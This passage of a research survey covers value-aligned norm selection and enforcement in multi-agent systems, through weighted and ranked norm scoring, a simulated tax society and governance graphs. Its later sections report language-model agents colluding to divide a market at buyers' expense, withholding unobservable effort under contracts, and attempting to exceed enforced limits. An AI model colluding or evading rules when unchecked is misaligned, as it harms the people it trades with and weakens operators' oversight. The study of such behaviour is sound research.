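| | Weight of religion | Adoption, religious respondents | Adoption, others | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
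| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Prohibiting something scores the opposite of permitting it, so the method recommends permitting both practices in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The weights could have changed only the Czech result on adoption, the only case where religious and other respondents took opposite sides. Swedes who called religion important were more favourable to both practices than Albanians who did not, so we learn little from how a country ranks its values unless we also know how its people interpret them.

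However, the values affect the recommendation less than the set-up suggests. Multiplying each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adding the results gives the average answer of everyone surveyed, apart from small differences when people skip questions. The method therefore recommends whatever the average respondent favours, as an ordinary opinion poll would. It also lets a majority's disapproval decide what a minority may do. In addition, the adoption scores come from a question about whether gay couples are as good parents as other couples, not whether the law should let them adopt.

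The researchers present the study as a proof of concept but have suggested larger uses, such as Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens propose and comment on legislation. By November 2017, its 11 completed consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles, well within what the software can handle. Somebody would still have to score every article against every value and record which articles conflict. Nobody put the chosen norms into force and measured the results in any of these examples.

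### Many weak norms against one strong one

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe two problems from their work on the numerical method. Support scores are hard to set and can bias the selection. The method also adds scores together, so several mediocre norms can outweigh one that promotes the most important value.

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) shows this with a longer list of airport norms. Society prefers free movement to safety, so free movement is worth 2 and safety 1. Letting everyone cross freely scores 2. Passport checks, security checks and customs forms score 1 each, so together they outscore it, with 3, although they promote the less preferred value.

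Drafting can cause the same problem. Suppose the marketplace operator splits norm B into one norm on keeping prices confidential and another on keeping delivery terms confidential, and gives both B's original scores. Under the original weights, their total is 0.96, compared with 0.58 for A. Anyone who helps draft the list could split norms in this way to favour a particular outcome.

In the 2020 paper's alternative, the designer ranks the values and marks which norms promote each one, without giving support scores. The program then ranks norms higher if they promote more important values, and chooses the set with the most norms of the highest rank. It uses lower ranks only to break ties. In the airport example, this is equivalent to giving free crossing a weight of 7 and each of the six safety norms a weight of 1, so free crossing outweighs all six together.

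On the marketplace, the operator could mark A and C as promoting fair dealing and B and D as promoting privacy. The operator has to drop the small scores for A's effect on privacy and B's effect on fair dealing, because the method doesn't allow mutually exclusive norms to promote the same value. The method selects A, C and D if fair dealing ranks first, and B, C and D if privacy does. These are the same two results as before, but the operator only had to decide which value matters more.

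Serramia and colleagues recommend the qualitative approach, partly because labels are easier to provide than numbers. But it goes to the other extreme, because a trivial gain for the top value outranks any number of serious gains for the others. Few people would accept this if the second-ranked value were safety. Yes-or-no labels also don't distinguish a norm that barely promotes a value from one that is essential to it. The doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) addresses this second problem with graded labels for how strongly a norm promotes or demotes a value.

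The 2023 paper returns to numerical support scores and gives them a clearer basis in judgements of actions. But it still adds the scores up, so many weak norms can beat a strong one. A designer can guard against this by running both methods. If they agree, the choice probably doesn't depend on how finely the norms were divided. If they disagree, the designer should look at which norms caused the difference.

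### When to use the method

Choosing norms from a list works best when the designer controls the rules, there are many candidates with clear conflicts between them, and there is little evidence yet about their effects. Each candidate must also be acceptable on its own, because the program only selects a combination. Serramia and colleagues note that the method is less useful where norms emerge among the agents. There it can only measure how well those norms fit the designer's values.

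The main limitation for a multi-agent system is that people judge in advance how well each norm supports a value. Norm C scores 0.5 for fair dealing whether 99 per cent of agents disclose what they are or only 10 per cent do. The total also leaves out how norms affect each other. For example, deleting buyer data after each sale could make it harder to trace a seller who repeatedly hides defects, which would weaken any norm against concealment.

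Agents can also respond to a norm in ways that reverse its intended effect. The operator gave the norm of publishing offers a score of 0.9 for fair dealing because buyers could compare prices. But selling agents can read the same offers and might use them to coordinate their prices. The operator would have to observe how selling agents behave once offers are public, in a simulation or in the market itself, because judging whether publishing is fair wouldn't reveal this.

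## Setting norms by simulating their effects

The marketplace operator can simulate trade with public offers to see whether making offers public helps buyers or leads sellers to coordinate their prices. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) turned this idea into a general method that judges norms only by their outcomes, not by anyone's advance view of the values they support.

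The designer has to think of the norms and give them adjustable parameters, and the method then looks for the best values. For example, in the norm "a seller who conceals a defect loses a deposit", the method could look for the best deposit between €0 and €200.

### From states to an alignment score

The work has five steps:

1. List the variables that describe the state of the system at any moment.
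2. Write the norms that govern how one state leads to the next, and give each parameter a permitted range.
3. Define a value criterion for each value.
4. Simulate many runs under a candidate norm set and average the scores of their final states.
5. Search for the parameters that give the highest average.

The average in step 4 estimates the alignment score. For a norm set *N* and a value *v*, the score is

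A(N, v) = E[cᵥ(s_end)]

where *cᵥ* is the value criterion, *s_end* is the state in which a run ends, and E is the expected value over all the runs that can happen under *N*. Runs differ because chance plays a part, for instance in who gets caught. If three runs end in states that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate is 0.7. A real estimate needs far more runs than that.

### A society of taxpayers and evaders

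Montes and Sierra demonstrate the method on a simulated society of 200 agents, each of which starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten are evaders, who try to avoid tax at every step, and the other 190 always pay. At each step, the simulation sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40 and then applies four norms.

| Norm | What it sets | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | The share of its wealth that an agent pays, for each wealth group | 0 to 100% |
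| Redistribution | The share of the common fund that each group gets back | Shares add up to 100% |
| Detection | The chance of catching an evader at each step | 0 to 50% |
| Fine | What a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0 to 100% |

The tax applies to an agent's whole wealth, not its income, and the common fund grows by 5 per cent before it is redistributed among the agents. Evaders still receive their group's share.

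The criterion for equality uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − 2G, where G = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here *xᵢ* is the wealth of agent *i*, *n* is the number of agents and *x̄* is their average wealth. *G* is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything. The fairness criterion is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, so fairness is 1 if all ten evaders do.

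Before any norms apply, the society scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. The fairness score is low because only about a fifth of the evaders happen to start in the poorest fifth of the society.

### The genetic search

The four norms have 12 parameters in total. Trying just ten values of each would produce a trillion combinations, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate settings by selecting and combining the better ones.

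The search starts with 100 random norm sets and scores each over 500 runs of 10 steps. It then picks each of two parents by drawing two sets at random and keeping the better one, and mixes the parents' parameters to produce new sets. If one parent catches evaders 20 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, a child's rate can fall anywhere between the two, or slightly outside. The new sets replace the old ones, except that the five best old sets are kept in place of the five worst new ones. The search ends when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 rounds without improvement, or after 500 rounds in total.

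This approach needs only the scores, not a formula for how each parameter affects them. Other search methods would also work. Montes and Sierra call the results optimal, but their search stops at the first score above 0.9, so better results may exist.

### What the search found

Montes and Sierra ran the search four times with different targets. The table lists tax rates and redistribution shares in order from the poorest group to the richest.

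| | Target: equality | Target: fairness | Target: both, multiplied | Target: the lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Redistribution (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Detection (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
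| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The norms tuned for equality tax every group at a fairly similar rate, so richer agents pay more, and they share the fund out fairly evenly. Wealth ends up almost equal, with a Gini index of about 0.025. But in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders finish as the richest members of society. The average over all runs is less extreme, with a fairness score of −0.28, which means that 36 per cent of evaders finish in the poorest fifth.

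The norms tuned for fairness tax the two richest groups at around 70 per cent, because evaders who escape detection end up there, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it tends to stay. The detection rate and the fine are about the same as before.

For the third search, Montes and Sierra multiplied the two scores, treating the product as negative if both scores were negative. This favors balanced scores, since 0.7 and 0.7 give 0.49, while 1 and 0.4 give 0.40. The resulting norms score well on both values and rely more on fines, which only evaders pay.

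### Which norms do the work

A designer may want to know which norms are worth enforcing. Removing them one at a time can mislead, because norms often depend on one another. Suppose a simulated marketplace scores 0.2 for fair dealing with no norms, 0.3 with only a duty to disclose defects, 0.2 with only inspections, and 0.8 with both. Inspections have no effect alone but make the duty to disclose much more effective.

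Montes and Sierra divide the credit using the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It is a norm's average contribution over every order in which the designer could add the norms. In the marketplace, the duty to disclose adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Inspections add 0 or 0.5, so theirs is 0.25. Together they account for the whole improvement of 0.6. For *n* norms, the Shapley value of norm *i* is

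φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [A(S ∪ {i}) − A(S)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other norms, and |S| is the number of norms in it. "Removing" a norm means resetting its parameters to a baseline under which the society never changes. In the tax society, the baseline has no taxes, detection or fines, and equal shares for all groups.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both, multiplied |
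|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The first two columns add up to the improvement, as they should. The last column adds up to 0.83 instead of 0.88, a gap too large to be rounding, so at least one published figure is probably slightly wrong.

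If equality is the only aim, the tax accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the designer could consider dropping the fine. For fairness, redistribution contributes as much as the fine. That should worry a designer, because redistribution affects everyone, so these norms punish evaders partly through a rule that also harms people who paid.

A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still matter. Montes and Sierra checked whether adding a norm ever lowers the score. It never does under the equality norms, so a Shapley value near zero there means that the norm contributes little. Under the norms for both values, adding a norm sometimes lowers the score, so the tax's Shapley value of 0.00 may result from gains in some combinations cancelling losses in others. Removing the tax could therefore still lower the score.

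### How far two values are compatible

Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree *d* under a norm set if both score at least *d*, so the highest possible degree is the lower of the two scores. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the norms tuned for equality and 0.60 under those tuned for fairness. In the conference talk *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) sums this up as promoting fairness indirectly leads to equality, but not the other way round.

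The baseline scores suggest instead that pursuing either value also improves the other. Compared with having no norms, the equality norms raise fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28, and the fairness norms raise equality by 0.26, from 0.34 to 0.60. The equality norms look bad for fairness only because other norms improve it much more. A designer who reports compatibility should therefore include the baseline too.

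The fourth search looked for the highest degree of compatibility and reached 0.74 on both equality and fairness. Its norms divide the society into two clusters, one with wealth above 50 and one below, and all the evaders are in the poorer cluster. Their fine is the harshest of the four, but they score 0.14 lower on fairness than the norms tuned for the product of the scores, and 0.03 higher on equality. Montes and Sierra accept that this may not be much of an improvement. Few designers would choose these norms unless they cared mainly about the lower-scoring value.

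Sierra describes the method as a loop in which the designer studies the Shapley values and the compatibility, revises the norms and searches again. Montes and Sierra would also let the designer revise the criteria at this point. Changing the criteria can correct a mistake, but it also lets an operator adjust the definition of fairness until the norms it prefers pass, so the operator should publish any change to the criteria and explain why it was made.

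### Searching for several values at once

A designer who multiplies the scores or takes the lower one has to choose how to trade equality against fairness before seeing what is possible. A multi-objective search leaves that choice until the end. It discards a norm set only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. None of the four sets that Montes and Sierra found beats another in this sense, so all four would survive. The surviving sets are called the Pareto front.

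*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) applied four existing algorithms of this type to two versions of the tax society, one with two values and one with five. In the second, the government wanted equality and the middle group wanted fairness. The richest group wanted the largest share of all wealth, the next richest wanted the largest gain from the common fund, and the poorest wanted low taxes. The best algorithm for two values was not the best for five, so a designer should try more than one.

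Someone still has to choose a norm set from the front, and Riad and colleagues let the simulated citizens vote. Each citizen picks a norm at random and votes for the norm set in which its parameter is highest, or highest for her own group if the norm distinguishes between groups. Her values do not affect her vote. As described, a citizen who picks the tax norm votes for the highest tax on herself. In the five-value version, the winning set taxes the poorest group at 71 per cent, more than any other group, although low taxes were all that group wanted.

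Riad and colleagues report a norm set that scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, and claim better results than Montes and Sierra. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Riad and colleagues' norms use a 92 per cent chance of catching evaders, although they describe the model as capping this at 50 per cent, and their redistribution shares add up to about 276 per cent. In the five-value version, one group gains 1.05 times the common fund, which is impossible if the shares add up to 100 per cent. Searching for norms that serve several values at once is still sensible, but these figures don't show that it finds better norms.

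### When only the last state counts

The alignment score measures only the state at the end of a run. An earlier version of the work, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), compares this to the view of a policy-maker with long-term targets. But a buyer cheated in the first week does not benefit if the market becomes fair by the tenth.

The definition in Sierra and colleagues averages a person's preferences over every change of state along a run. Whether the intermediate states affect the result depends on where the preferences come from. Suppose the preference for a change is half the difference between the scores of the two states, and a run's privacy score goes from 0.2 to −0.8 and then to 0.6. The preferences for the two changes are −0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.1. A run that rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 in two steps also averages 0.1. The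 intermediate scores cancel out, so for runs of equal length this average ranks norm sets exactly as the final state does.

A designer who cares about what happens during a run should score the states themselves. Montes and Sierra mention taking the average or the minimum over all its states. In the example, the minimum is −0.8, which shows the period of poor privacy.

### People who obey and end up poor

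Under the norms tuned for fairness, most of the agents who paid their taxes end up in the lower half of the wealth range. The fairness score is still 0.93 because it depends only on where the evaders fall in that range. It would be just as high if every agent who paid lost most of its wealth, provided the evaders lost more.

The method offers some protection. The Shapley values show how much of the punishment comes from redistribution, and searching for norms that serve both values shifts the burden towards fines. A designer could also rerun the search with a third criterion, such as the share of honest agents who finish no poorer than they started. However, checking compatibility only reveals conflicts between values that somebody has written down. Nobody had written down that honest taxpayers should not suffer, and Montes and Sierra noticed the problem by looking at plots of who ended up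 with what. Designers should look at such plots for the best few norm sets before adopting one.

### Agents that adapt

The taxpayers in this society pay up to 79 per cent of their wealth at every step without working less, hiding anything or leaving. Whether an agent evades tax is fixed, regardless of how high the tax or the fine is. Montes and Sierra deliberately kept the agents simple to focus on the search. Their method also allows agents that reason, including ones that weigh the gain from breaking a norm against the risk, and they expect the best norms to depend on what the agents are like.

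Language models can simulate agents that respond to the norms. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated workers, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, decide how many hours to work. Each has a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model, the planner, sets the tax rates, gives the workers a "tax year" to adapt, and then adjusts the rates based on the resulting welfare.

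The workers took about 120 steps to settle after each change. With tax years of 8 steps, the planner reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare. With 128 steps it reached 90 per cent, and longer years brought no further gain. A designer who scores a norm too early therefore measures the effects of the agents' adjustment as well as those of the norm. Ten steps were enough in the tax society only because its agents had nothing to learn.

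Karten and colleagues compare their planner with the Saez formula, a standard result in economics for calculating tax rates from how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In their abstract they claim an improvement over the formula, but in their list of contributions they claim only similar welfare. The formula assumes people's responsiveness stays fixed, whereas in a simulation the planner can observe how it shifts when rates change.

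### Searching over norms in plain language

When the agents can read, the search can change a norm's wording as well as its numbers. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for the best written rules for six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B. The agents form two teams on a small grid, where they gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least, which gives agents a reason to sabotage one another. The score for a run is

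S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where *P* is progress on the projects, *V* is the share of agents that survive and *C* is the frequency of attacks and thefts. Because four of the six agents are always eliminated, the score cannot exceed 0.6.

The search resembles the genetic algorithm, except that a language model writes the new candidate rules after reading logs of the agents' actions. Rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249 on average. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a description of the game scored 0.332, and the rules the search found scored 0.556. The top rule was to deposit materials immediately. Agents told to be helpful and honest spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and other social acts, compared with 0.9 per cent under the new rules.

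The gap is large, but it mostly reflects how well each set of rules suits one game. The helpful, harmless and honest rules also produced the same survival rate and no conflict, so their score differs only because of productivity. The prompt for Claude described how the game works but not the formula for the score, whereas the search could test its rules against that score for 30 rounds.

Each run also takes a lot of compute when the agents are language models. Scoring one generation of the tax society takes 100 million agent-steps (200 agents, 10 steps, 500 runs and 100 candidates), which is trivial for simple programs but not for language models. Kumar and colleagues scored each candidate on only two runs. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, and the winner's average fell from 0.577 during the search to 0.556 over ten runs. Three searches that used a single population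 ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, so a designer should repeat the search before trusting its result.

### When the incentives change

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, tests what happens to such rules when conditions change. Six agents play a game in which each receives 10 tokens a round and can put some into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally. Each token contributed is therefore worth 1.5 to the group but only 0.25 to the agent that contributed it, so an agent earns more by keeping its tokens. The search found rules that tell agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to pay a token to punish anyone who gives less. These rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.380 for rules the agents proposed and voted on themselves, and 0.332 for no rules.

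The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so every token in the pool lost a quarter of its value. Agents under the searched rules, which had previously scored best, kept contributing and punishing and now scored worst, at 0.477. Agents with no rules scored 0.513, and those that wrote their own rules for the new game scored 0.536. A designer can guard against such a reversal by scoring each set of norms under several sets of incentives, and by repeating the search when fees or prices change. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search and letting the agents amend them, but they have not tested this.

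In a third game, where agents traded goods in pairs, neither kind of rule made a significant difference. This game most resembled a marketplace, but its score rose with the volume of trade, not with honesty, so the result does not show that norms fail to improve fair dealing.

### How lifelike the agents are

Replacing rule-based agents with language models in a simulation can change which groups appear to do best. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared the two in the same kind of simulated society. When resources were plentiful, societies of rule-based agents typically did best with a mix of altruistic and selfish members. With smaller language models, groups that started out selfish often survived longer, while altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved.

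Language models are also unreliable stand-ins for people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents value profiles based on the World Values Survey, and in nearly half of cases the agents did not show those values even at the start. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) describes how simulated agents tend to share an "average persona" and lack the variety of a real population. A simulation like that of Karten and colleagues may therefore be weak evidence of how American taxpayers would respond.

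This problem is smaller when the real system also consists of language-model agents. The marketplace operator doesn't need a model to imitate human sellers if the sellers use that model to negotiate. The operator still has to guess what instructions the sellers give their agents and which models they will switch to next year.

### Simulating the marketplace

The operator could combine both types of agent. Simple programs need little computing power, so the operator could use them to search widely over the size of the deposit, the share of laptops to inspect and the delay before offers become public. It could then test the 20 best norm sets with language-model agents from several developers, along with a few sets that did badly in the first stage, in case the simple agents' results were misleading. In both stages it should include a version with no norms, and let the agents trade until their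 behaviour settles.

The criteria need another check before the search begins, because a search will exploit any flaw in them. The operator's score for fair dealing, 1 − 10 × D/P, divides the loss from hidden defects by the price. A laptop with a hidden defect worth €30 scores 0 if it sells for €300, but 0.25 if it sells for €400. If public offers help sellers keep prices high, they raise the score, so the search would favour publishing offers because of the very effect the operator was worried about. Dividing by the laptop's value without the defect, instead of its price, removes this reward. To penalise price coordination, the operator also needs a separate criterion for prices, such as how far they rise above those in simulated markets where sellers cannot see one another's offers.

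## Making agents keep the norms

An operator may use a simulation to choose a €100 deposit for selling agents, but buyers benefit only if real agents keep the norm that the deposit backs. To get them to keep it, the operator can build the norm into the system, penalise breaches, or rely on agents that are disposed to comply even when nobody is checking.

Building a norm into the system is the most dependable option where the system controls the act. In Abdullah X's main file-sharing experiment, a detailed written rule worked as well as software that checked a file's original permission. When a follow-up reworded the tasks, agents given the written rule broke it in 1.7 per cent of episodes, while the software still blocked every violation.

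But a barrier covers only the acts it was designed for, and agents can shift to other kinds of misconduct. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose whether to cooperate and how much effort to put in. The agents agreed a contract, but the software that enforced it could not observe effort. Agents told to pursue only their own payoff cooperated 82 per cent of the time in one game, yet often held back effort. They earned 63 per cent as much as agents who had no contract but were told to maximise the group's payoff.

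Developers can also train an agent to behave acceptably even when that makes its task harder. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on text games with one reward for finishing the task and another for good conduct. The second reward came from a classifier trained on a children's comic strip about a well-behaved boy and a badly behaved one. In one game, a superhero could finish sooner by beating an informant than by doing him a favour. Letting the agent learn the task and using the classifier to re-rank its options at each step worked better than adding the two rewards together. The marketplace operator can't retrain other firms' agents this way, but it can choose which agents to admit.

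### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a breach is worth 10 to an agent and the operator detects 30 per cent of breaches. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, a fine *F* deters it only if 0.3*F* is more than 10, so the fine must exceed 33.3. If the agent forfeits the gain when caught, it keeps the 10 in only 70 per cent of cases. Its expected gain is then 7, so 0.3*F* must be more than 7 and the fine must exceed 23.3.

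To deter a breach worth *G* with a detection rate of *p*, the fine must exceed *G*/*p* if an agent that is caught keeps the gain, and *G*(1 − *p*)/*p* if it does not. The table shows these thresholds for a breach worth 10.

| Detection rate | Minimum fine if the agent keeps the gain | Minimum fine if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| 60% | 16.7 | 6.7 |
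| 90% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

In the laptop example, hiding the worn battery raised the price from €320 to €380, a gain of €60. If the operator catches 30 per cent of such sellers and makes them refund the €60, it also has to fine them more than €140 to make hiding the battery unprofitable on average. If the most it can take as a fine is a €50 deposit, it would need to catch about 55 per cent. It could ask for a larger deposit, but that would keep out honest people who sell one laptop every few years. A seller who can return under a new name also has little to lose beyond the deposit.

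Wrongful fines weaken the deterrent. If the operator mistakenly fines 5 per cent of honest agents, a breach raises the chance of a fine by only 25 percentage points, from 5 to 30 per cent. To deter a breach that gains the agent 10, which it keeps even if fined, the fine then has to exceed 40 instead of 33.3.

### Do language-model agents respond as the arithmetic assumes?

The calculation describes an agent that knows the detection rate and the fine and maximises its average payoff. Language models respond to payoffs, but they don't follow this calculation exactly. In Abdullah X's experiment, the violation rate among agents with no rule rose from 0 to 20.8 per cent as the reward for keeping the file inside the organisation fell from 10 to 2.

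Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents fished from a shared pond. When software enforced a limit on each catch, selfish agents still tried to exceed it in 28.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 38.7 per cent without enforcement. The researchers interpret this as a remaining intent to cheat, but the software only reduced excessive catches to the limit, so the agents lost nothing by trying.

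A fine can also work without the agent doing any calculation, because the seller who loses the deposit can change his agent's instructions or switch to another agent. This takes longer than deterring the agent directly, and it fails if the seller never finds out why he was fined. The operator should therefore send penalty notices to principals as well as to their agents.

### Governance graphs

*Institutional AI*, by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), sets out penalties in a public structure called a governance graph. Each agent is in one of a few states, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its state determines what it may do. Arrows show the permitted moves between states. Each arrow has a trigger, such as evidence of a breach, and a waiting period before the agent can make the same move again. Some arrows let an agent return to the active state by complying.

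A public file called the manifest lists the states, moves and penalties, along with norms written in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. A program called the Oracle checks the agents' public behaviour for breaches, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties that the manifest specifies. The system records each step in an append-only log. Neither program needs access to an agent's reasoning, so one manifest can govern agents from many developers.

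The smallest useful graph has two states, active and suspended, and about three settings. It treats a seller who forgot to mention a scratch the same as one who hides dead batteries every week. Pierucci and colleagues warn that this may frighten off cautious agents while aggressive ones accept an occasional suspension as a normal part of doing business. A four-state graph with warnings and fines can treat the two sellers differently, but it has at least 18 settings, which are harder to get right.

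Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach makes large systems easier to check. With 300 agents, there are 44,850 pairs that might behave badly together, but the designer has to check the graph only once. This argument overstates how much work is saved, because part of checking the graph is showing that penalties outweigh the gains from a breach. Those gains and the chance of detection can change with the number and type of agents.

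Their proof that penalties work also assumes that the system punishes every breach. It requires only that the penalty exceed the gain, so a fine of 11 would be enough to deter a breach worth 10. But if the system detects only 30 per cent of breaches, that fine costs the agent 3.3 on average. The companion experiment uses a better condition, that the penalty times the chance of incurring it must at least equal the gain.

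### A test on collusion

The experiment, also titled *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested a governance graph in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, up to 100 units in total per round. The researchers based the market on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each firm made one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* was the two firms' total output.

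With these figures, when the firms compete normally, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800, at the buyers' expense.

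A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes from round to round, but could not message its rival. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each of the others, which made six line-ups. Each line-up had 15 runs under each of three regimes, or 90 runs per regime:

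- No rule. The firms received only their business instructions.
- A written prohibition. The prompt forbade collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms' decisions.
- The governance graph. Each round, a notice told the firms their status, any penalties and how to recover their standing.

Under the graph, a firm's first offence brought a warning. Further offences brought fines of 35, then 75, then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and persistent offenders could face suspension. Two consecutive rounds of better behaviour earned a credit that reduced the penalty. On the figures above, a firm gains about $356 a round by dividing the market, and the lowest fine on an $1,800 profit is $630. A firm that weighs the gain against the expected fine would be deterred by the lowest fine if the chance of incurring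 it is above 56 per cent, and by the highest if the chance is above about 20 per cent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion through specialisation and concentration. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. With these figures, normal competition gives a specialisation of about 0.27 and a concentration of about 0.54. Both reach 1 if the firms divide the market completely. The researchers calculated how far each measure exceeded its competitive level, as a fraction of that level, and combined the results into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

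| | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess specialisation (the more specialised firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

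The graph lowered the average score in all six line-ups. The written prohibition had mixed effects. It reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

### How much the fines explain

The firms seem to have adjusted after being punished, rather than complying from the start to avoid penalties. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The first penalty took effect around round 5 on average. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm whose most recent fine dated from round 11 still had penalised status in round 25, with no clean rounds counted towards its recovery.

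The fines may explain only part of the improvement. The notices also repeatedly instructed firms to diversify their production, which lowers the collusion score. The written prohibition banned specialising but gave firms no feedback on whether they were doing it. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines contributed.

The collusion score is also calculated from quantities that the Oracle was monitoring, and it ignores prices. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. The price is $70, as high as when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns $1,500, more than under competition. The collusion score is still 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The Oracle might have caught this arrangement, since it also looked for suspiciously similar quantities. Profits fell under the graph, but that figure includes the fines,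 so we can't tell from it how much buyers gained.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the market is narrow, with two firms, no hidden information, and no firms entering or leaving. They tuned the penalties in pilot runs on the same market, then fixed them before the runs they report. On the electronics marketplace, hidden defects don't appear in a public record, so the operator would probably detect a smaller share of breaches.

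### The case for prosocial agents

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues argue that incentives alone can't secure the best outcome, because contracts are incomplete. They prove that under any "realistic mechanism", self-interested agents lose some achievable welfare when the best action depends on something a contract can't take into account. The wording is "common mechanism" in the version listed for the conference ICML 2026.

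The proof assumes that, in some situations, no available mechanism makes the best outcome stable among selfish agents. A loss follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the argument depends mainly on whether real systems meet it. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything, or if there is no limit on payments for the right outcome. Few real systems come close to meeting either condition.

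Their remedy is agents that also value the welfare of others. Such an agent maximises

V = u + λW

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is everyone's total payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the total. Suppose extra effort costs an agent 3 and benefits its partner by 5. The total rises by 2, so the agent makes the effort if 2λ is more than 3, meaning λ is above 1.5.

To test this, the researchers had five models play the games with hidden effort. They told some agents to be selfish, told others to maximise the group's payoff, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows average efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect. A score of 100 is the best joint outcome.

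| | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be selfish | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Told to be prosocial | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

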